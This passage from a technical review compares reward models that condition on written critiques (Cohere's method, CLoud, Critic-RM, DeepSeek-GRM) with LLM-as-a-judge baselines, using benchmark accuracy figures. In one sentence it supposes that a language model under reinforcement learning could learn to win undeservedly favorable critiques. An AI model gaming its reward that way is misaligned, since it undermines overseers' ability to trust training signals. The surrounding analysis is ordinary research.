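Ye and colleagues describe the single-response judge as a possible upper bound on what a distilled model could achieve. Their reward models far exceeded it on Reasoning and Chat Hard, and the judge was also more accurate when it wrote a critique first. They conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge, and that the written reasoning improves the decision.

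The 6.7% on Reasoning is a weak basis for this argument. It is too far below chance to be explained only by Command R+ being bad at spotting bugs. Ye and colleagues report that Command R+ gave both responses the same score in many of the failures, and they counted ties as errors. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) follows the usual RewardBench convention of giving ties half a point. If every failure on Reasoning were a tie, that convention would raise the accuracy to 53.4%. Ye and colleagues do not report how many failures were ties, so we know only that the accuracy under this convention lies between 6.7% and 53.4%.

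The same problem affects the 30-point gain from writing a critique first, which may reflect better judgement or only fewer ties. Ye and colleagues note that the critiques spread out the scores of tied pairs. But ties count as failures, so breaking them at random would also raise accuracy, as about half would be broken correctly. If nearly all the failures were ties, random tie-breaking would bring the judge to about 53%, higher than the 36.9% it reached with critiques.

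Ties also discard information from the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, but the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues compared this with averaging all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. When the judges scored responses from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, the usual procedure produced ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The weighted average identified the better response in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, respectively.

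With weighted averages, Llama 3.1 8B reached 81.9% on Reasoning, about the same as the Cohere reward model with Command R+'s critiques. Its accuracy fell to 70.2% when it wrote an explanation before the score. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in most of their scoring tests, and suggest that explaining first commits a model to one line of reasoning, so it loses its initial uncertainty. They used different models and prompts from Cohere's, and Llama 3.1 is newer than the models Cohere tested. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that a written critique reliably improves a judge's decision.

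A judge's score is not a strict upper bound for a model distilled from it. The distilled model can produce finer scores than whole numbers from 0 to 10, and it can average out some of the noise in the thousands of verdicts it learns from. The method also isn't pure distillation, because the reward model learns from human labels too. Without any critiques, the plain reward model built on Command 35B still got 71.8% on Reasoning.

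### A stronger baseline for Command R+

Lambert and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested Command R+ as a judge by giving it both responses at once and having it choose between them. It got 70.4% on Reasoning, compared with 6.7% when Ye and colleagues had it score each response separately, so the lower figure mostly reflects how they asked for the verdict.

The reward model with Command R+'s critiques beats this judge on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning but loses heavily on Chat. Overall, the judge leads by 69.7% to 61.4% when the four categories count equally, but the reward model leads by 69.0% to 67.7% when every example counts equally.

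The Reasoning scores are the best evidence that the method adds something beyond the critic's own judgement. The reward model scored 71.8% without critiques and 81.4% with them, while the judge scored 70.4%. A reward model that merely repeated the critic's verdicts would have stayed near 70%.

This result still doesn't show that the written reasoning helped. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time but make different mistakes can do better together, even if neither explains anything. The critique might help only by indicating how much the critic liked the response. A direct test would give the reward model the critic's score instead of the critique. If accuracy rose just as much, the reasoning would be unnecessary. Another useful comparison would be a reward model trained without critiques on the critic's own preferences, which is the usual form of distillation. Ye and colleagues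 report neither experiment.

### GPT-4 Turbo as a judge

The paper does not report how well GPT-4 Turbo, the critic behind the 40-to-1 claim, performs as a judge. Lambert and colleagues tested the same version, gpt-4-0125-preview, as a judge that compares two responses. It averaged 85.9% across the four categories, against 68.0% and 70.4% for the reward models built with its critiques on Command 35B and Command R. Without Chat, the judge still leads, with 82.8% against 77.9% and 81.2%.

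Both reward models clearly beat the judge only on Chat Hard, where they scored 79.6% and 82.5% against its 74.3%. That category is especially hard for a judge, since 319 of its 456 pairs come from adversarial sets written to mislead language-model judges. The apparent bias against polished responses may also have helped the reward models there. On Reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques brought the model built on Command 35B close to the judge's 86.9% but not past it. This would be expected if the reward model were mostly picking up GPT-4 Turbo's judgement, so distillation remains a possible explanation for the gain from the best critic.

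GPT-4 Turbo's score as a judge also changes what the 40-to-1 ratio means. It used none of Cohere's preference pairs, yet scored higher than the plain reward model trained on 200,000. A developer who could afford GPT-4 Turbo's critiques for every response could have used it to pick the better response directly, without the 5,000 labels or the reward model.

One practical reason to train the reward model anyway is that reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each response, while this judge only picks a winner. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any position bias. The critique-conditioned model needs four critiques. But a judge can also score responses one at a time if the developer has access to its probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by averaging its possible scores,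 weighted by their probabilities. It reached 88.0% on RewardBench with one call per response, no written explanation and no reward-model training.

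## How does the method compare with reward models that write their own critiques?

Several later reward models write their own critiques, so they don't need a separate critic to score a response. Researchers at Meta compared the approaches on the same preference pairs. With all of the data, the method of Ye and colleagues scored about one point higher on RewardBench than a plain reward model, and the best model with self-generated critiques scored about four points higher than the plain model. With a tenth of the data, the gain from Ye and colleagues' method grew to nearly five points.

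### Who writes the critique and what produces the score

In Ye et al.'s method, a separate critic writes the critique and the reward model's scoring layer turns it into a number. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues kept the scoring layer but trained the reward model to write the critique itself, a design they call CLoud. Critic-RM, designed by Yu and colleagues at Meta, scores responses the same way but is trained differently.

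Generative reward models drop the scoring layer and express the judgement as text. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a critique and then a one-word verdict, whose probability serves as the score. Yu and colleagues object that this design is specific to checking mathematics and hard to extend to questions without a right answer. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model to write its reasoning and a verdict. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes out numerical scores.

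| Design | Who writes the critique | What produces the score | Models needed to score a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic (SynRM) | Another language model | Scoring layer | Critic and reward model |
| CLoud | The reward model | Scoring layer | Reward model |
| Critic-RM | The reward model | Scoring layer | Reward model |
| Generative Verifiers | The reward model | Probability of a verdict word | Reward model |
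| Generative Reward Models | The reward model | Verdict in text | Reward model |
| DeepSeek-GRM | The reward model | Scores from 1 to 10 in text | Reward model, plus an optional filter |

### How CLoud learns to critique

Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then chose the better response and wrote a critique of both. The preference labels therefore came from a language model, whereas Cohere's came from people. Training had three steps:

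1. Fine-tune a Llama 3 base model to write critiques like those of the 405B model.
2. Have the fine-tuned model critique the same responses, and replace the 405B model's critiques with its own.
3. Add a scoring layer, and train the whole model on the self-generated critiques to score responses and write critiques at the same time.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLoud}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

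Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the critique-conditioned loss without a margin, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is large when the model gives the critiques a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The second term preserves the model's ability to write critiques while it learns to score.

CLoud raised average RewardBench accuracy over a plain reward model by 4.65 points for the 8B model and 5.84 points for the 70B model. On Chat and Safety, the 8B CLoud model scored higher than the 70B plain model.

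Ankner and colleagues also tested whether the extra accuracy led to better responses. For each of 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared each pick with a response from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud's picks won more often than the plain model's, by 1.84 percentage points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. These gains are much smaller than those on RewardBench. The judge had also labelled the training pairs and written the original critiques, so the test may slightly favour CLoud, which learned from both.

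### Why the critiques must match

To test whether the second step was necessary, Ankner and colleagues trained some models to score responses with the 405B model's critiques. At test time these models used their own critiques, and their average RewardBench accuracy was lower than CLoud's by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B. Subtracting these losses from CLoud's gains leaves the 8B model about one point worse than a plain reward model. The best-of-16 win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which cancels the gain at both sizes.

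The scoring layer had learned how much weight to give critiques from a 405B model, which is usually right when it reports a bug. An 8B model is more likely to miss real bugs and report imaginary ones, but the scoring layer gives its critiques the same weight. The larger loss at 8B fits this explanation, since the 8B model's critiques presumably differ more from the 405B model's.

Ye and colleagues avoid the mismatch by keeping the same critic at test time, so the reward model still has the strong critic's help, including with errors it could not have found alone. CLoud gives up that help but needs only one model. Ankner and colleagues call the Cohere work the most similar to theirs and name this as the difference. Their experiment also suggests that switching to a cheaper critic after training would reduce accuracy.

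### Critic-RM

CLoud still needs a stronger model to write the first critiques. Yu and colleagues removed this requirement by having the starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write and select its own training critiques:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. A pair stays in the training set only if the response that the label marks as better has the higher average score.
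3. The model then refines the critiques, either by summarising the ten into new ones or by rating them and keeping the best two.

Training goes through the remaining data twice and gradually shifts from writing critiques to scoring. The loss at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = w(t)\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + \big(1 - w(t)\big)\,\ell_{\text{score}}$$

The weight $w(t)$ stays at 1 during the first pass, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, it falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from seeing many different critiques, while reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same pairs for long. Accuracy was lower when they kept the weight constant or reversed the order.

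The filter uses preference labels, which do not exist for new responses. The critiques it keeps will therefore agree with the labels more often than the critiques the model writes at test time, which could cause a milder form of the mismatch that hurt CLoud. The filter still seems to help overall, since accuracy fell without it, especially on Chat Hard.

### An outside test of the Cohere method

Yu and colleagues also trained their own version of the Cohere method, called SynRM, which is the closest thing to an independent replication. All the models in the comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same preference pairs, drawn from public datasets with human labels and from synthetic mathematics and safety data. Yu and colleagues do not name the critic used for SynRM, so the comparison cannot show how much a particular critic helped.

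The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent. The Critic-RM column is for the version that rates critiques and keeps the best.

| Share of training data | Plain reward model | SynRM | CLoud | Critic-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

These results support the Cohere finding that critiques help most when preference data is scarce. SynRM's lead over the plain model shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.9 as the amount of data grows, and the 0.9-point gap could be due to chance. With 10% of the data, SynRM almost matches the plain model trained on all of it, so one pair with critiques was about as useful as ten ordinary pairs here. This is well below the 40 that Ye and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo.

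SynRM's and CLoud's scores are never more than 0.4 points apart, so it made little difference whether the reward model or a separate critic wrote the critiques. Critic-RM's lead may come from better critiques, as its paper argues, but its filter also removes preference pairs with doubtful labels. Yu and colleagues found that removing noisy pairs improved a plain reward model too, so part of the lead may come from cleaner data rather than from critiques.

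The results also help explain two unexpected findings in the Cohere experiments. SynRM scored 97.5% on Chat and the plain model 98.3%, so Cohere's below-chance Chat scores probably came from its data or training settings, not from the method. Critiques also did not reduce the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which, like Command R, had already been through preference training. Prior preference training therefore cannot fully explain why critiques reduced Command R's average accuracy.

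However, critiques helped the Cohere models most on Reasoning and hardly at all on Safety, but SynRM, with 10% of the data, gained 15.5 points on Safety and only 1.1 on Reasoning. Different prompts may explain this. Cohere's critique prompt did not mention harm, whereas Yu and colleagues wrote separate prompts for chat, mathematics, code and safety. Their safety prompt defines the better response as the one that declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. RewardBench uses nearly the same rule to decide its Safety pairs. If SynRM used the same prompts, some of its gain came from having that rule in the prompt.

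Yu and colleagues also tested whether critiques make reward models less dependent on superficial features. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones. The two present the final answer in different formats, so a reward model can pick the right solution by its format alone. When the researchers gave both solutions the same format, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost 0.7 and 0.4 points. They did not report this test for SynRM.

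### Does higher accuracy produce a better language model?

Ye and colleagues relied on earlier work for this link and did not test it with their own reward models. In Yu and colleagues' best-of-16 test, Critic-RM picked better responses than CLoud or a plain reward model, but the test did not include SynRM.

Best-of-N selection is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, because the language model never changes. During reinforcement learning, the language model could learn to write responses that get undeservedly favorable critiques, and neither RewardBench nor a best-of-16 test would reveal this.

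Newer evidence is mixed on whether more accurate reward models are more useful. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each one to choose among 16 responses to each question from several other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

RewardBench 2 scores were much less closely linked to results when 17 reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Low-scoring reward models improved it less, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similar results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored highly.

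*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models after training.

The Cohere reward models were far from the top, so this negative correlation may not apply to them. If the pattern on RewardBench 2 carries over, the 11.5-point gain from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques on Command 35B could well matter because it starts from a low score, while the 0.9-point gain in Meta's comparison probably would not. The importance of a shared starting model raises another question, since the method's critic often comes from a different model family than the reward model. The reinforcement learning experiments did not test reward models with a separate critic.

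### Generative reward models in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds a step before the critique. The model reads the prompt and all the candidate responses, then writes principles for judging them. It then critiques the responses against these principles and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

Training begins with judgements sampled from existing models. The researchers discard those that disagree with the preference labels, along with prompts that the model always judges correctly. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles seem to matter, since average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

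Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with other designs, training them all from Gemma-2-27B and, where the formats allowed, on the same data. Two of the test sets come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One has human preferences and the other has questions with checkable answers. Another test set, RMB, covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to the reward model survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

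| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | **68.6** |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | **68.7** |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | **69.9** |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | **72.8** |

CLoud's advantage on RewardBench is only 0.3 points here, compared with 1.2 in Meta's comparison and about 5 in the original CLoud paper. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, so the original figure may be too high and the later ones too low.

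The plain model was best on questions with checkable answers, where it beat DeepSeek-GRM by 6.9 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that written critiques help most with reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM did better on RMB and RewardBench.

It also gained more from repeated judgements. Summing the scores from eight judgements raised its average by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for CLoud. Liu and colleagues attribute CLoud's small gain to its scores varying little even when its critiques changed a lot. The critiques may have reached the same verdict in different words, or the scoring layer may have made little use of them. The Cohere models could also be making little use of their critiques.

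The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. The best result uses 32 written judgements and a second reward model that discards the weaker half. Liu and colleagues leave using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so, like the Cohere method, it hasn't been tested there.

Written critiques are not necessary for a high score either. In the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, the top model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs only a number. It averages 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a language-model judge. Gemini scores higher on mathematics, 89.8% to 77.6%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of writing a critique.

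More recent work has returned to human critiques, which Ye and colleagues tried briefly at the start of their project. If the reward depends only on the final verdict, as in DeepSeek-GRM, the model is rewarded for a correct verdict even when its critique is bad. It also has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a pair are wrong.

*EnGRICH* (October 2026) addresses both problems with a small set of human critiques. A separate model learns from them which criteria people apply, then produces criteria for preference pairs that have labels but no critiques. During training, the generative reward model is rewarded for critiques that cover the key points, and is given those points as guidance when all its attempts fail. The method improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks for both starting models. The researchers also measured how closely the critiques matched human ones, using only pairs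 that every model had judged correctly so that differences in verdict accuracy would not affect the comparison.
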